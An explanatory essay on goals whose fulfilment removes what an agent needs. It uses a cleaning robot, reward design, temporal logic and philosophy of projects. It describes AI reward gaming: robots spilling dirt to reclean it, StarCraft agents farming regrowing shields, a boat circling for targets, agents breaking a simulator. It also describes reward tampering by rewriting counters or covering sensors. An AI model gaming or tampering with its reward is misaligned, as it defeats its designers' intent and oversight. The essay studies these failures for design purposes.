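# Goals whose fulfilment would remove what the agent needs to pursue them

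## The problem, shown with a cleaning robot

Some goals use up what an agent needs to pursue them. A cleaner needs dirt and a hunter needs prey, and every success leaves less of either. Whether this gives the agent a reason to hold back or to bring in more depends on what its score measures. Russell and Norvig (1995) give an example in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They suggest judging a vacuuming robot by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift, but warn in a footnote that "you often get what you ask for". A clever agent, they say, will carry in a load of dirt each morning, quickly clean it up and score well. They add that the owner really wants to measure how clean the floor is, but weighing the dirt is easier.

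A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* has a simpler version of the trick. The robot cleans up the dirt, dumps all of it on the floor and cleans it up again. Because this robot reuses dirt it has already collected, locking the front door would not stop it, as it would the 1995 robot, which needs dirt from outside.

### One room and four actions

One room is enough to show the problem. The room is either dirty or clean, and it starts dirty. At each time step, a robot takes one of four actions. It can clean, which makes a dirty room clean; spill, which makes a clean room dirty; wait, which leaves the room as it is; or stop, which switches the robot off permanently. In the simplest version, a clean room gets dirty again only if the robot spills. In a more realistic variant, dust also settles on a clean floor with a fixed probability at each step.

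The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical score. An *agent* is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. In this example, the agent is the robot, which has a sensor for dirt and four possible actions. Its *objective* is what its designer has set it to maximise, such as the number of times it cleans the room. Russell and Norvig argue that outside observers should set this standard, because some agents would delude themselves about their own success. A *reward* is the number the agent receives at one time step. For example, the robot might receive 1 point when it removes the dirt and 0 when it waits.

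The *return* adds the rewards up, usually counting later ones for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The *discount factor*, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that cleans the room at once and then stops has a return of 1. If it waits one step first, the return is 0.9, and if it waits two steps, 0.81. Murphy gives a second way to read the same number: a discount factor of γ amounts to assuming a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. At 0.9, then, the robot plans as if it ran a one-in-ten risk, every step, of somebody unplugging it. This reading helps with goals that use up their own material, since a robot that will probably not be running tomorrow gains little by saving dirt for tomorrow.

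An *episode* is one complete run, such as a shift that begins with a dirty room. It ends when the agent enters a *terminal state*, which it cannot leave and in which it receives no more reward. The robot enters this state by stopping. It earns no points for stopping or for anything after that, even if the floor is still spotless.

### Paying for cleanings, or for a clean room

Suppose the designer gives the robot 1 point each time it turns a dirty room into a clean one. This is an *event reward*, given when something happens. A *state reward* depends on how things are, for example 1 point for every time step that ends with the room clean. Over five steps, a robot that cleans once and then waits gets 1 point under the event reward and 5 under the state reward. A robot that cleans, spills, cleans, spills and cleans again gets 3 under either, so it beats the waiting robot only under the event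 reward. Deducting points for each spill can put the waiting robot ahead under the event reward too, and a smaller deduction is enough if the robot discounts future rewards heavily.

The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* proposes fixing this by awarding one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. The chapter's general rule is to score what one wants in the environment rather than how one thinks the agent should behave. Under this measure, the robot gains nothing from having dirt to clean. If every movement loses the robot a point, the better agent stays put once it knows that no dirt remains. If dirt can come back, it should check occasionally and clean again as necessary.

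The state reward has its own complication, though, because it gives the robot a reason to keep running after the room is clean. With γ = 0.9, a room that is clean from the first step onwards gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. If the robot cleans at the first step and stops at the second, the rewards end and the return is only 1. The best plan is therefore to clean and then wait in the clean room for ever. Most owners would be satisfied with that, but an owner who also wants the robot switched off has to add that to the objective.

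Event rewards probably persist because they are easy to write down. *The Vacuum World*, course software from the University of Washington, describes its scoring rule as 100 points for each piece of dirt vacuumed up, minus 1 for each step and minus 1,000 if the robot does not return home. The code counts the pieces of dirt inside the robot's body, although the description sounds like the score in the 1995 footnote. A robot would therefore gain nothing by tipping out dirt and sucking it up again, but it could still raise its score if it found a way to bring in dirt from outside. The one-line description is not enough to tell which of these tricks would work.

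### Finishing, preserving, manufacturing and farming

The *enabling condition* of a goal is whatever must exist or hold for the agent to keep pursuing it. For the cleaning robot, this is dirt. Under the event reward, a robot that removes the last of the dirt loses its future reward, while under the state reward it loses nothing. An agent can treat its enabling condition in four ways.

*Finishing* means fulfilling the goal in a way that ends the enabling condition, without then restoring it. The robot cleans the room and then waits or stops. Someone who mends a dripping tap in their own kitchen also finishes, and is glad to have no more taps to mend.

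*Preserving* means holding back from fulfilment, or protecting the enabling condition, so that the pursuit can continue. A robot that left dirt on the floor for later would be preserving it, though it would have little reason to, because dirt, unlike prey, does not multiply when left alone. *Should bounties be used in wild animal management programs?*, from the animal-welfare charity RSPCA Australia, mentions anecdotal evidence that shooters who collected a bounty on foxes eased off during breeding periods to ensure "next year's crop". This is thin evidence by itself, but it fits with PestSmart's *Economic Evaluation* (2020), an Australian study of bounty schemes, which reports that participants often regard the payment as a continuing source of income rather than an incentive to do more pest control.

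*Manufacturing* means creating the enabling condition when it is absent, as the 1995 robot does with its morning load. The best-known human case comes from Hanoi in 1902, when the French colonial rulers offered residents money for severed rat tails during an epidemic of bubonic plague. The historian Michael Vann examines the episode in Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*. According to Everything Everywhere's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre of 1902*, a popular retelling, people brought rats into the city for their tails, and some in the surrounding countryside bred them. Others preserved the enabling condition by cutting off a rat's tail and releasing the animal so that it could breed. The retelling does not indicate how many people did any of this.

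*Farming* is a cycle in which the agent collects reward, lets or makes the enabling condition return, and collects again. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) quotes a story about the researcher Tom Griffiths and his young daughter. She swept some rubbish off the floor with a toy brush and pan and put it in the bin, and he praised her. She promptly tipped the rubbish back onto the floor so that she could sweep it up and earn praise again.

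The girl had to make her own mess, so her cycle included some manufacturing. Other cycles depend on a condition that returns by itself, and trained agents have found several of these in games. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, includes an example from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of agents fights another army. The designers rewarded the team for damage to enemy units, including lost shield points. Units of one race, the Protoss, regrow their shields over time. When the agents could have destroyed these units, they let the shields recover instead, attacked again and repeated the cycle. They had to preserve the units to keep farming them, because dead units don't regrow shields.

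Dharna and colleagues also retell the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the player earns points for hitting targets along the course. The agent's reward did not depend on winning the race. It found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20 percent more than human players on average.

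### Two problems that resemble this one

Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to stay in operation. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes Stuart Russell, one of the textbook's two authors: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. But an agent won't necessarily pursue staying in operation just because it would be useful, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges the usual argument at this step. Even if the argument holds, it concerns a different condition from the one the cleaning robot faces. A coffee robot needs its battery until the coffee arrives, but delivering the coffee does not rid the kitchen of batteries. The robot also doesn't need the kitchen to stay short of coffee. A cleaning robot on an event reward, however, needs dirt, and each cleaning removes some of it.

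Predicting the two problems also requires different information. The argument about staying in operation is meant to cover agents whose final goals are unknown. Tarsney finds some truth in the broader claim that such agents have reason to seek power, but thinks it may be of little use for prediction without substantive information about their goals. Nobody can begin to predict whether a robot will protect dirt without knowing what it is rewarded for. The problems can still occur together, since a robot that earns reward by cleaning up its own spills also loses future reward when somebody switches it off.

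The other related problem is interference with the reward signal. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use "reward tampering" for an agent's inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, which excludes merely gaming a reward function. An agent can tamper by changing the function that computes the reward, as the cleaning robot would if it rewrote its points counter. It can also corrupt the information that function receives about the world, as the robot would if it covered its dirt sensor. A robot that spills does neither, because the dirt and the cleaning are real and its counter is accurate.

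*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an office robot that could go wrong in both ways. If it is rewarded for seeing no messes, it might close its eyes; if it is rewarded for cleaning messes, it may create work for itself. Bounty hunters can also corrupt the evidence without increasing the number of foxes. RSPCA Australia describes frauds that include claiming for road kill and for fox parts from outside the control zone.

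A designer has to distinguish gaming from tampering because they need different repairs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats gaming as solvable in principle by improving the model that assigns the reward, whereas tampering might require stronger protection for the software and hardware behind it. Sealing the points counter does not discourage spilling. A state reward does, but the robot still has as much reason as before to throw a cloth over the sensor.

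### The order of work

A designer who wants the room to get clean and stay clean should first identify what the goal counts. The cleaning robot's goal could count cleanings or time steps in which the room is clean, and the Washington code is a reminder to check the scoring rule itself. The designer should then compare the returns from finishing, waiting and spilling, taking the environment into account. A reward for hitting targets is much safer on a course where the targets do not come back, and Dharna and colleagues doubt that the boat would have learned to circle for ever if the course had had no lagoon or a slightly different layout of targets.

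If the calculation favours anything other than finishing, the designer rewrites the objective and repeats the calculation. The trained agent is worth testing only once the calculation favours finishing. The test is still necessary because the calculation covers only the actions the designer thought to put in the model, and the agent may find others during training. Dharna and colleagues report that after the StarCraft researchers patched the shield exploit, the agents broke the simulator.

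## Identifying what the goal counts: a result, a lasting state, repeated events or the pursuit itself

"Clean the room" can express at least four different goals. An owner with guests arriving at six has a *result goal*, because the room only has to be clean at some point before they come. A hospital has a *lasting-state goal*, because it wants the room clean and kept that way. A designer who awards a robot a point for each cleaning gives it a *repeated-event goal*. Someone who enjoys cleaning and wants above all to be doing it has a *pursuit goal*. All four goals are reasons to clean a dirty room, so an observer learns little about which one an agent has until the room is clean and the agent's behaviour can differ.

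Imagining three changes shows sooner what the goal counts. In the first, dust blows back in an hour after the cleaning. In the second, somebody offers a doormat that will keep out all dirt for good. In the third, somebody installs a button that cleans the room instantly and without effort. The table shows how an agent that has only the goal named on the left would react to each change.

| Goal | Dust blows back in | The doormat | The button | Once the room is clean |
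|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | No loss | Indifferent | Presses it once | Has nothing left to do |
| Lasting state | A loss | Wants it | Presses it whenever dirt appears | Keeps watch |
| Repeated events | A new opportunity | Refuses it | Presses it after every new mess | Needs more dirt |
| Pursuit | A new opportunity | Refuses it | Leaves it alone | Needs more work |

The doormat test is probably the most useful of these for a designer, because an agent that would refuse the doormat has something to lose from finishing. The button test distinguishes an agent that wants many cleanings, and would gladly get them with little effort, from one that wants the work itself. The textbook robot that carries in dirt each morning is the first kind, so it would keep pressing the button.

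The same questions can show that people have written down a different goal from the one they hold. The French administrators in Hanoi wanted a city with few rats, which is a lasting state, but they paid for tails, each of which came from a separate event. Keeping rats out for good would have satisfied the administrators but not the people breeding rats for the bounty.

### Eventually, always, again and again

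Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with symbols for when a statement is true, which makes the first three rows of the table exact. Here *p* stands for a statement whose truth can change over time, such as "the room is clean". *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) uses two symbols that cover most of what is needed here.

◇p means "eventually p" and is true if some sequence of events, starting now, ends with p true. □p means "always p", or that p will never be false. It abbreviates ¬◇¬p, where ¬ means "not". Because "eventually" includes the present, Creel and colleagues use LATER p for something still to come. It abbreviates ¬p ∧ ◇p, where ∧ means "and", so it is true when p is false now but will be true at some point.

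If p means "the room is clean", a result goal is ◇p (p is true at some point) and a lasting-state goal is □p (p is true from now on). If the room starts dirty, □p is already false, and the most the robot can achieve is ◇□p, meaning that the room becomes clean and stays clean. Reversing the symbols gives □◇p, or "again and again p", so at every moment p is either true or will be true later.

The formula □◇p does not require anything to recur. If p means "the room is clean", a room that is never dirty also makes □◇p true. A repeated-event goal has to describe a change, so let *c* mean "a dirty room has just become clean". This can be true only if the room was dirty one step earlier, so for *c* to be true again and again, the room must be dirty again and again, which is □◇¬p. That formula is the negation of ◇□p, which means that the room eventually becomes clean and stays clean. A robot with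 this repeated-event goal therefore cannot fulfil it and also leave the room clean for good, however well designed the robot is.

If the robot cleans the room and then waits forever, the room is eventually clean (◇p) and eventually stays clean (◇□p), but cleaning does not recur forever (□◇c is false). If it alternates forever between cleaning and spilling, ◇p and □◇c are true and ◇□p is false. If it cleans, spills and then stops for good, only ◇p is true, so the robot has fulfilled its result goal but left the room dirty. Finishing, in the sense of permanently ending the condition that makes cleaning possible, corresponds to ◇□p. A designer who specifies ◇p requires only that the room be clean at least once.

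The formulas leave out quantity. The formula □◇c is true of a robot that lasts forever and cleans once a century, but false of one that cleans a million times before it wears out. A reward for each cleaning, with any ordinary discount factor, would give the second robot a much higher return. Logic identifies the kind of goal, but predicting what the agent does about it still requires calculating returns.

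These formulas don't capture a pursuit goal either. Two rooms could go from dirty to clean at the same moments, one because somebody scrubbed the floor and the other because somebody pressed the button, and the same formulas would be true of both. Adding a statement *w* for "the robot is at work" and requiring □w comes closer, but □w would also be true of a robot that pushed a brush around a spotless floor for ever, whereas someone who enjoys cleaning presumably wants to be getting something clean.

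### Why an achieved goal lapses

A result goal also needs some rule about when the agent may give it up. The standard formal treatment is by Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, who aimed to specify how artificial agents should balance beliefs, goals and intentions. As Creel and colleagues set it out, an agent has an *achievement goal* for p if two things hold. It believes that p is false, and it has chosen that p should be true later. A *persistent goal*, which is Cohen and Levesque's version of a commitment, adds a condition on giving up:

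persistent goal for p = the agent chooses LATER p ∧ the agent believes ¬p ∧ before it stops choosing LATER p, it comes to believe either p or □¬p

□¬p means that p will never be true. A committed agent may therefore drop the goal only once it thinks it has succeeded or thinks success is impossible. It may not drop the goal because of cost, boredom or a better option, which is why Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call such an agent fanatically committed.

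The robot with this goal for a clean room starts out believing that the room is dirty and chooses a future in which it is clean. It cleans, looks, and comes to believe that the room is clean. Dropping the goal is then unavoidable, not just permitted. In the theory, an agent believes whatever is true in every course of events that fits its beliefs, and it chooses from among those courses. Once the robot believes the room is clean, the room is clean now in every course it can choose. LATER p requires that the room not be clean now, so the robot cannot choose a course that satisfies it.

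Spilling would allow this robot to adopt the goal again, but nothing in the definition makes having the goal worth anything to the robot. To have a reason to spill, it would need a further goal, such as cleaning as often as possible or always having something to aim at. A persistent goal is therefore an extreme case of a satiable one, since further success adds nothing.

Once the goal lapses, the robot has no reason to restore the dirt, but it also has no reason to keep the room clean. If it later knocks over a plant pot on another errand, it has not violated the goal. The goal also lapses when the robot merely believes the room is clean, so if the dirt sensor fails, the robot may stop in a dirty room with no remaining commitment to clean it.

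The computer scientist Munindar Singh found another problem in Cohen and Levesque's original theory, which assumes that agents do not keep persistent goals for ever. Singh pointed out that this assumption, together with the definition of a persistent goal and an agent whose beliefs about the goal are reliable, can guarantee that the goal comes true even if the agent never does anything about it. In trying to repair the theory, Creel and colleagues replace the guarantee with an assumption that agents do not put off acting indefinitely. They need this assumption because the definition does not by itself exclude a robot that is always about to clean.

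Singh also objects that Cohen and Levesque's theory prevents an agent from intentionally repeating an action. They treat the intention to perform an action as a persistent goal to have done it. An agent that has just rung an alarm believes it has done so, so it cannot have that goal and therefore cannot intentionally ring the alarm again. Creel and colleagues answer that an action aims at an outcome, and that the outcome changes. A lumberjack's next stroke is meant to cut deeper than the last, and a second ring warns whoever is in earshot now. They conclude that an agent should intend an action only for its expected outcome, not for its own sake. This rule is reasonable for a planning system, but it excludes pursuit goals by definition, and people do seem to have them.

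### Projects that remove themselves

When John Stuart Mill was 20 and already committed to reforming the world, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about at once, and realized he would not. In *The Midlife Crisis*, Setiya (2014) uses this as a model of the feeling people can have after success that each project is worthwhile but the succession of them is empty.

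Setiya's explanation depends on a distinction between two kinds of activity. A *telic* activity (from the Greek *telos*, an end), such as walking home or writing an essay, aims at a point where it will be over. An *atelic* activity, such as going for a walk with no destination or spending time with friends, has no such point, so one can stop doing it but cannot complete it. He thinks, with some hesitation about a notoriously difficult passage, that Aristotle had this distinction in mind in the *Metaphysics*. Somebody who is learning something has not yet learned it, and Aristotle calls such incomplete action *kinesis*. Seeing, by contrast, is whole at every moment, because somebody who is seeing has already seen.

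Setiya argues that people's aims give purpose to their lives, but that pursuing a telic aim means trying to reach a point where there is nothing left to pursue. Failure is bad, and success removes the project from the person's life along with the purpose it gave. He compares this to making friends for the sake of saying goodbye. Starting another project does not help, because the person will relate to it in the same way, and living for ever would only add more projects of the same kind.

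Setiya locates the trouble in how a person engages with what they value, so it would remain even if they had an endless supply of projects. His complaint applies only to agents that value being engaged in a project as well as its result, as Mill evidently did. The robot whose goal has lapsed has lost nothing it valued, since the project mattered to it only as a way to get a clean room.

Setiya's remedy is to care more about atelic ends, partly by reversing the order of reasons. For example, one would write an essay on Aristotle in order to study him, rather than study him in order to write the essay. Setiya does not want people to stop valuing results, and he admits that nobody can do philosophy without reading a particular book or working through a particular problem, and these get finished. An atelic end has no built-in stopping point, but pursuing it uses up telic projects, so it still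 has an enabling condition in the sense used for the cleaning robot.

In *Against Seizing the Day*, Kauppinen replies to Setiya that completing a project need not remove it from a person's life. A finished project can reveal better goals, as when a philosophy degree enables someone to see that a question is worth years of work. It can also make the person better able to pursue later goals. And some projects are stages towards an ideal that nobody fully achieves, as when a musician masters one technique and finds another beyond it. When projects build on one another, finishing one does not return the person to where they started. Kauppinen concedes that Setiya's description fits some projects, such as visiting Paris merely to have been there.

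Kauppinen also argues against the remedy. Suppose a philosopher is working on a puzzle about knowledge and decides that solving it is pointless but working on it is wonderful. Kauppinen thinks this combination is incoherent, since working seriously on the puzzle requires caring whether one solves it. "Futility, it seems to me, is contagious," he writes, meaning that if there is no reason to reach the end, there is no reason to engage in the activity directed at it either.

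If this is right, it explains why brushing a spotless floor would disappoint someone who loves cleaning. It seems true of most work, but it may be too strong as a general rule, because games look like a counterexample.

Kauppinen also distinguishes projects whose result lasts by itself from projects that realise a value only while somebody keeps working at them. Somebody who digs a canal from Lake Saimaa to the Baltic can stop once it is dug, because the canal remains. Governing a country and caring for a town's abandoned pets are projects of the second kind, which Kauppinen calls *reflexive*. In the table, these are better classed as lasting-state goals than as pursuit goals. They are never completed because the world keeps disturbing the state they aim at, but the carer acts for the animals' sake and would be failing if the animals did badly, however much care they received. Kauppinen notes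 that the work would end if people stopped abandoning pets, and nothing in his account suggests that the carer should regret that on the animals' behalf.

### Wanting something to overcome

Arthur Schopenhauer, to whom both Setiya and Kauppinen are responding, thought that getting what one wants inevitably disappoints. Reginster (2007), in *Nietzsche's New Happiness*, reconstructs Schopenhauer's reasoning from the example of thirst. Water appeals to thirsty people because they need it, and it stops appealing once their thirst is gone. This explains why the pleasure fades, but not why boredom, which Schopenhauer regarded as a real torment, replaces it when the person lacks nothing in particular.

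Reginster answers that people, as Schopenhauer describes them, also desire to have something to desire. They cannot satisfy this desire and their other desires at the same time. A thirsty person has something to want but suffers from not having it, and after drinking suffers from having nothing left to want. This is why Schopenhauer pictures life as a pendulum between pain and boredom, and advises giving up desire altogether. Setiya thinks the pain is exaggerated, since a scientist can prefer to have solved a problem without being miserable in the meantime, and can enjoy getting closer to a solution.

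On Reginster's reading, Friedrich Nietzsche corrected the view that boredom is simply a lack of desires. A prisoner who badly wants to get out can still be bored. People with plenty to do are bored if it is too easy, and they can tire even of achievements that they rightly think valuable. The bored person lacks a challenging activity, and Reginster takes Nietzsche's "will to power" to be the desire for one, or more exactly, a desire to overcome resistance in the pursuit of something else. Satisfying this desire requires a definite aim, an obstacle to it, and success in overcoming the obstacle. But success removes the obstacle, and so removes one of the things the desire requires, as when someone who loves competing ends the match by winning it.

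Reginster calls this the paradox of the will to power, meaning that its satisfaction brings about its own dissatisfaction. He denies that this makes the desire self-defeating, because an agent can satisfy it again and again by overcoming new things, though never once and for all. Schopenhauer and Nietzsche thus describe much the same cycle but disagree about its value. Schopenhauer thinks it shows that happiness is impossible, while Nietzsche puts it at the centre of what he calls a new happiness.

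Reginster argues that undoing a success and repeating it would not count toward this goal, because the agent has already overcome that resistance. This separates the goal from the scoring rules that lead to farming. A robot that kept spilling and cleaning up the same dirt would gain nothing after the first round. It would need a new kind of mess, and perhaps a worse one. Rewarding only novel or difficult successes might therefore stop a robot from spilling the same dirt all day, but give it a reason to look for bigger problems.

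Krch (2014), in *Nietzsche's Account of Human Excellence*, defends Reginster's interpretation that Nietzsche held this view, basing the defence on Nietzsche's published books. He doubts that Reginster's own evidence proves it. Reginster relies on an unpublished note in which Nietzsche says that all growth involves striving against resistance. Krch objects that an agent may have to overcome resistance in everything it does and still care only about its original aim. He also reports Ivan Soll's objection that "power" ordinarily names a capacity, so it would be odd for Nietzsche to mean an activity by it.

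In *Nietzsche on Productive Resistance*, Siemens (2018) gives resistance a smaller role. In a late note that Siemens analyses, the will to resistance follows from a more basic will to grow, since whatever grows will meet opposition. Strong agents seek opposition because it stimulates them, but Siemens argues that Nietzsche also points towards forms of power that do not depend on resistance. An agent whose basic will is to grow would want obstacles as long as they helped it grow, and could do without them if something else worked better.

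Krch's objection is useful beyond the dispute about Nietzsche, which need not be settled here. An agent that keeps overcoming obstacles may want the obstacles, or may just have a goal that is hard to reach. Offering it an easy route to the goal would help show which explanation is right.

### Taking up an end for the sake of the struggle

Golfers could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but they hit it with a stick from several hundred metres away instead. The philosopher Bernard Suits based his definition of games on such choices. In the short version that The Marginalian (2026) quotes, playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Every game has what Suits calls a *prelusory* goal, which can be described without mentioning the game, such as the ball being in the hole, whereas winning makes sense only within the game. The players accept rules that forbid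 the more efficient means because those rules make the activity possible. Suits adds that introducing needless obstacles anywhere else would be irrational, while in a game it seems to be essential.

A golfer can want three different things: to get the ball in the hole, to win, or to play. Nguyen, in *Games and the art of agency*, separates the last two. In *achievement play*, people play because they want to win. In *striving play*, they adopt the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle it makes possible, which reverses the usual relation between means and end. Nguyen calls such an end disposable, and Camp explains that a player can drop it afterwards without much damage to their lasting values. She compares this to the common practice of taking up knitting or kickboxing for health or company. Striving play may differ in that the player often has to stop thinking about the ulterior purpose,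 because the game becomes dull for someone who keeps remembering that the score does not matter.

Nguyen describes playing a game called Sign, in which the players had worked out signs for "home", "love" and "parents" and were trying to make themselves understood. They could presumably all have talked instead, but during the game their wish to be understood was real enough to absorb them.

A striving player who deliberately leaves an opponent's king alone so that the chess game can go on has stopped trying to win, and has thereby lost the struggle they came for. Reginster similarly says that people in a contest are not really playing unless they do what they can to win. An agent that values the pursuit in this sense therefore has a reason not to preserve its target during the pursuit. It seeks obstacles at other times, by choosing a stronger opponent beforehand or setting up the board again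 afterwards. An agent with a repeated-event goal lacks that reason. The StarCraft agents that let enemy shields recover were rewarded for damage, and sparing the enemy helped them collect more reward.

Players who set up the board for another game, or take the ball out of the hole to play again, recreate the conditions they need to keep playing, and this harms no one. A firefighter who loves fighting fires would have to start a fire to do the same, which would endanger people.

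### Making obstacles and welcoming them

Does valuing a pursuit give an agent a reason to create obstacles, or only to welcome those it meets? Setiya quotes Aristotle's remark in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a man who turned his friends into enemies in order to have a battle would seem absolutely murderous. Setiya adds, on Mill's behalf, that it would be insane to foster injustice to create a need for reform.

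Both examples concern activities whose value comes from the trouble they remove. Suppose a leaking pipe does 1 unit of damage a day and would go on leaking for 100 days. A plumber who mends it after one day prevents 99 units of damage, which is a good reason to mend a pipe that already leaks. But a plumber who makes the leak and mends it a day later has caused 1 unit of damage. The 99 units prevented by the repair don't offset this, because there would have been no leak without the plumber. If the repair is valuable only because it keeps the floor dry, making leaks to mend them is always a loss. A scoring rule that credits the plumber with 99 for each repair would wrongly reward making leaks.

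Suppose the plumber also enjoys plumbing, and that the enjoyment is worth *v* apart from any good the plumbing does. Let *h* be the damage done before the repair and *k* the value of what the plumber gives up to make the leak. By the plumber's own standard, making the leak is worthwhile whenever *v* > *h* + *k*. Valuing the pursuit therefore gives the plumber a reason to create the obstacle, though *h* and *k* together may outweigh it. In golf, *h* is close to zero, so a modest enjoyment is enough. Suits's claim that needless obstacles are irrational outside games holds for agents who want only the result or the lasting state, since for them *v* is zero.

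For many people, having caused the trouble themselves would probably spoil the enjoyment of fixing it. The plumber may find that v disappears once the leak is their own work. Kauppinen's argument about futility supports this, since a repair that nobody would have needed is hardly something to be proud of. But Kauppinen is writing about what would justify finding a life meaningful, and an agent's objective may contain no such condition. A robot with a counter for difficult repairs would also count the ones it had made necessary, unless the designer excluded them.

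Excluding leaks that the plumber causes does not solve everything. A plumber who gets v only from leaks that arise without their involvement never drills a hole. But if they notice a pipe about to burst, and tightening it now would cost *m*, they compare a loss of m with a gain of v − h from letting it burst and then mending it. With v = 3, h = 2 and m = 1, letting it burst comes out 2 units better. The plumber creates no obstacles, but has a reason to leave the conditions for them in place.

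Reginster's contrast between power and control also applies here. Someone who wants control must be ready to overcome any resistance but is just as content to meet none, while someone with a will to power, as Reginster reads it, deliberately seeks resistance. He writes of seeking and finding it, and his examples are unsolved problems and undiscovered worlds, which are plentiful. He does not discuss what such an agent should do if they ran out. The obvious next step for an agent that wants to overcome resistance and can find none is to create some, and an agent able to give itself new desires could even do so without looking for any first.

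Most human goals combine more than one of these kinds. Kauppinen imagines Lisa, a volunteer who runs a dog shelter well for years and is justifiably proud of it. If people in her town stopped abandoning dogs, she might be delighted and also miss the work. How much she missed it would be a fair measure of v. As long as v stayed smaller than her concern for the dogs, nobody would need to worry that she would try to keep the shelter full.

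## Calculating whether the agent will finish, prolong or postpone

An agent that is rewarded for every step a job stays open is usually rewarded for finishing it too. For simple jobs, a one-line calculation shows whether finishing the job or keeping it open is worth more.

### A wage against a prize

Suppose the cleaning robot can end its shift at any step by driving into a cupboard and switching itself off, and that its designer gives it a prize of B points for doing so. Until then, it collects a wage of *a* points at every step for patrolling the room. If it goes to the cupboard now, its return is B. If it patrols for ever, its return is

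S = a + γa + γ²a + γ³a + …

Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term. So S − γS = a, which means that S = a/(1 − γ). The robot does better by patrolling whenever

a/(1 − γ) > B, or equivalently a > (1 − γ)B.

With γ = 0.99 and a reward of B = 10 for finishing, patrolling forever is worth more than finishing if it earns more than 0.1 points a step. A designer who adds 0.2 points a step to mildly encourage the agent to keep moving makes patrolling worth 20, twice the reward for finishing.

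If a discount factor of 0.99 is treated as a 1% chance of interruption at each step, the robot can expect to work for about 100 steps, so it compares the prize with the total reward from those steps.

| Discount factor | Steps of wages that the prize has to beat | Wage above which a prize of 10 loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

If the robot can run for ever and does not discount at all, any positive wage beats any prize.

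The robot could also patrol for a while and collect the prize later. Waiting one step brings a + γB instead of B, which is better exactly when a > (1 − γ)B, the same condition as before. After that step, the robot faces the same choice, so if waiting was better the first time, it always will be. With a constant wage and prize, the robot therefore goes to the cupboard at once or never.

With a deadline, the robot's best plan can be to postpone finishing. Suppose the wage is 0.2, the prize is 10 and the shift has 50 steps left. The best plan is to patrol for 49 steps and go to the cupboard on the last one, for a return of about 13.9. Patrolling to the end without collecting the prize would bring only 7.9. For the first 49 steps, the robot would behave exactly like one that would never finish.

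Finishing also becomes more attractive if the opportunity might disappear, perhaps because a colleague puts the robot away. If the chance of this is *q* at each step, the robot should discount by γ(1 − q) instead of γ. With q = 0.05, the wage would have to exceed about 0.6, instead of 0.1, to keep the robot out of the cupboard.

The other change is to keep giving the robot points after it finishes. If it receives *s* points a step from the finishing step onwards, as well as the prize, it prolongs the job only when a > s + (1 − γ)B. When *s* is at least as large as *a*, any prize is enough to stop it prolonging the job. A state reward for a clean room works like this as long as the robot stays switched on.

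### A prize against a cycle

The same method works for farming. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per cleaning and alternates between cleaning and spilling, so that it earns 1 point every two steps. Starting with a dirty room, the cycle is worth

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)

Suppose the robot can instead end the shift now for a prize of 100. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, repeating the cycle is worth about 50, so the robot takes the prize. At γ = 0.999, it is worth about 500, so the robot keeps repeating the cycle. The two options are worth the same at a γ of about 0.995.

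Engineers often treat the discount factor as a technical setting. An engineer might raise it from 0.99 to 0.999 so that a robot learns to plan longer routes, then find that the robot no longer finishes its task, even though the goal is unchanged.

A cycle that gives a reward of *r* every *k* steps is worth *r*/(1 − γᵏ). When γ is close to 1, this is nearly the same as receiving *r*/*k* at every step, so a designer can estimate the danger by dividing the reward from one cycle by the number of steps it takes. The calculation is the same whether the dirt comes back by itself or the robot spills it. It changes for prey that breeds when left alone, because waiting increases the later catch.

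### Survival bias and termination bias

Researchers in imitation learning encountered this arithmetic by accident. An imitation learner works from recordings of an expert rather than a reward set by a designer. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a method from 2016, a second program called the *discriminator* estimates the probability D that a given action in a given state came from the expert. The learner receives more reward when D is higher.

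Two common formulas for this reward were −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both rise with D, which encourages imitation, but their signs create different incentives to end the episode. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that these methods implicitly assigned a reward of zero to everything after an episode ended. The learner therefore gains by prolonging the episode if every step earns a positive reward (*survival bias*), and by ending it if every step earns a negative one (*termination bias*).

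Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. A learner might go from the middle back to the start once before finishing. With a discriminator fully trained on these two paths, the positive formula gives about 0.30 for going from start to middle, 0.48 for going from middle to goal, and close to 0 for going back, which the expert never does. At γ = 0.99, the expert's path has a return of 0.77 and the path with the detour has a return of 1.06. The direct path would have the higher return only if the reward for the first move were below 0.01.

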